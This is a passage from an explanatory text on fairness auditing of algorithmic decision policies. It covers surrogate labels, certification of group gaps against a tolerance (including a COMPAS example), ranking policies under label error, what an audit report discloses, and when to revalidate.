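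Selvaraj and colleagues used similar verdicts in their audit of prior authorization software, but allowed only for random variation. Their 95% interval for the gap between women and men was −1.7 to 0.7 points, within their five-point tolerance. Because they treated nurses' decisions as correct, the conclusion that the gap is within tolerance holds for every pattern of mistakes only if the nurses misjudged no more than about 1.6% of cases of each sex. The interval for race, −4.8 to 3.7 points, was also within the tolerance, but they called that result inconclusive because the audit had only a 51% chance of detecting a five-point gap and the interval crossed the tolerance once they adjusted for the medical guideline involved.

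### Certifying a violation

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (October 2026) shows how much the verdict can depend on the tolerance. It compares the precision of COMPAS's high-risk rating, meaning the share of defendants with that rating who were re-arrested, for Black and white defendants. Precision was higher for Black defendants, and the method puts the gap at 2.5 percentage points or more with 90% confidence. That certifies a violation if the tolerance is one point, but not if it is three. The gap could still be more than three points, and in the ProPublica figures given earlier it was about four.

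The certificate covers only random variation in the Black defendants' results. The calculation treats the white defendants' precision as exact, although the researchers estimated it from the same records. It also assumes that re-arrest correctly identifies who reoffended. An auditor who thought there could plausibly be 13 hidden white reoffenders per 1,000, the breakdown value given earlier, could not certify a violation at either tolerance.

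The paper's screening methods catch more violations than certification but raise more false alarms. In simulated audits of 26 groups whose gaps all exactly equalled the tolerance, the most sensitive screening method wrongly flagged at least one group 90% of the time, compared with 5% for certification. When every group exceeded the tolerance by a moderate amount, that method found 46% of the violations and certification found 12%. Screening is therefore useful for deciding which groups to examine more closely, but a report should not present a screening flag as an established violation.

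### Ranking policies and measuring gaps

A surrogate that is too inaccurate for these verdicts may still be good enough to show which of two policies is better. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) explains that some of the uncertainty cancels in the comparison when the two policies make the same decision.

Suppose two policies agree on 900 of 1,000 cases. Whatever the right answers are, both policies get the same number of those 900 right, so these cases cancel out when we compare their accuracy. According to the surrogate labels, policy 1 is right on 80 of the other 100 and policy 2 on 20. Even if 25 of those 100 labels are wrong and correcting every one helps policy 2, policy 1 is still ahead by 55 to 45. Policy 1's overall error rate is much less certain because it also depends on the labels for the 900 cases.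 Guerdan and colleagues prove that this cancellation narrows the range of possible differences in accuracy and in true and false positive rates, but not in precision.

The mixing formula gives another reason. Independent errors shrink the difference between each policy's true and false positive rates by the same factor, so ranking the policies by that difference gives the same order. However, the factor varies with a group's base rate. The table uses the earlier surrogate, which has 90% sensitivity and specificity.

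| | True positive rate minus false positive rate, both groups | Measured in group A (50% positive) | Measured in group B (10% positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 60 points | 48 points | 29 points |
| Policy 2 | 40 points | 32 points | 20 points |

The surrogate correctly ranks policy 1 first in both groups, but it makes both policies look much worse for group B.

Even the ranking of two policies is unreliable if one makes more of the same mistakes as the surrogate. For example, a model trained to predict healthcare costs will usually score better than one trained to predict illness when the auditor judges both by cost.

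Ma and Zhao (2026) state the general condition in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* They study scientists who use a model's predictions to choose between designs instead of testing each one. The model's choices are always within ε of the best available option if and only if it never reverses the order of two options whose true values differ by more than ε. Its numerical accuracy matters only where it helps rank the options correctly, and a model with an almost perfect fit can still pick the worst option.

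One study tested 432 fitted models on design tasks where every true result was known. In one setting, the usual measure of fit, R², had a correlation of only 0.33 with the quality of the choices made using the models. A better measure came from repeatedly using a model to choose from a random set of options and checking the choice against the true results. With 120 rounds, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.80 in every setting. The tasks involved tuning and designing neural networks, so the figures may not apply to decision policies. Auditors should still test a surrogate on the task they will use it for. They should test a surrogate for ranking policies on pairs of policies whose order is known, and one for measuring group gaps on groups whose gap is known.

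### What the report must disclose

Readers can judge an audit only if they know how the labels were made. Juni and colleagues want every fairness claim to name the source of its labels and to give the size of a gap as well as its significance. American courts also generally look for both statistical and practical significance, according to Chien and colleagues. An audit report should include:

- The ideal label as a full sentence, including the decision it assumes.
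- The source of each surrogate label, and any data, models or staff that the surrogate shares with the policy.
- Every surrogate the auditor tried, with the results for each.
- The surrogate's error rates by group and by decision, with the number of trusted cases behind each figure.
- The tolerance and the assumed limits on error, with the date the auditor fixed them.
- The measured gap, its possible range and the breakdown value.
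- The cases left out and why. Chien and colleagues illustrate how an investigation's findings can change with the groups of records available.
- Who paid for the audit, who chose the surrogate and who could change the report before publication.

### Who should choose the surrogate

The audited firm often knows its records best, but it also has an interest in the result. A sensible division is for the firm to propose surrogates and explain how it produces its records, and for someone with no stake in the outcome to choose among them before seeing any results. The firm can object in writing, and the auditor can publish the results under the firm's preferred surrogate next to the others. Selvaraj and colleagues chose both the labels and the tolerance for the audit of their own company's product, though their paper calls for routine independent audits.

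An auditor's independence helps little if the firm controls the data. Chien and colleagues found that American enforcement agencies can compel companies to hand over records but often receive incomplete or inconsistent ones, because of poor documentation or deliberate withholding. Disclosure laws can help. Mortgage lenders must report data on their lending, and a federal agency's research using that data became evidence in a class action against Navy Federal Credit Union.

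A firm can also exploit a surrogate that somebody else chose. If the surrogate makes one policy in 100 look much fairer than it is, a firm that tests 100 policies has a 63% chance of finding at least one such policy. The firm is likely to submit that policy because it scores best. Ma and Zhao prove a similar result for designs, and recommend checking the options a model selects rather than checking a random sample. An auditor should likewise collect trusted labels for the policy the firm submits, and ask how many others the firm tested.

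### When to validate again

Ma and Zhao treat permission to rely on a model as a licence that expires when the model is retrained or the cases change. Only new true results can renew it, because a model that supplies its own evidence can confirm its own mistakes. For an audit, the events that call for new checks include:

- Retraining the policy or moving its threshold.
- Updating the language model that produces the labels.
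- Changing how staff record the proxy outcome.
- Using the policy on a new population.

Some changes give no visible signal, so the auditor should also set a date for the next check. Some tools estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence while real outcomes are still missing. Solozobov warns that they work only if that confidence remains well calibrated. Calibration usually fails when the link between the inputs and the outcome changes, and the tools then tend to overestimate performance just when the firm most needs an accurate figure.

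Solozobov also scored, from 0 to 1, how well the available evidence supported decisions about a fraud model. After 60 days without new labels, the score was 0.42 when nothing had changed and 0.24 when the link between transactions and fraud had changed. The study does not establish which score should trigger a new audit, so each organisation has to set its own limit. Regularly collecting a small trusted sample is a more direct safeguard, because it can reveal new surrogate errors even when the inputs look unchanged.
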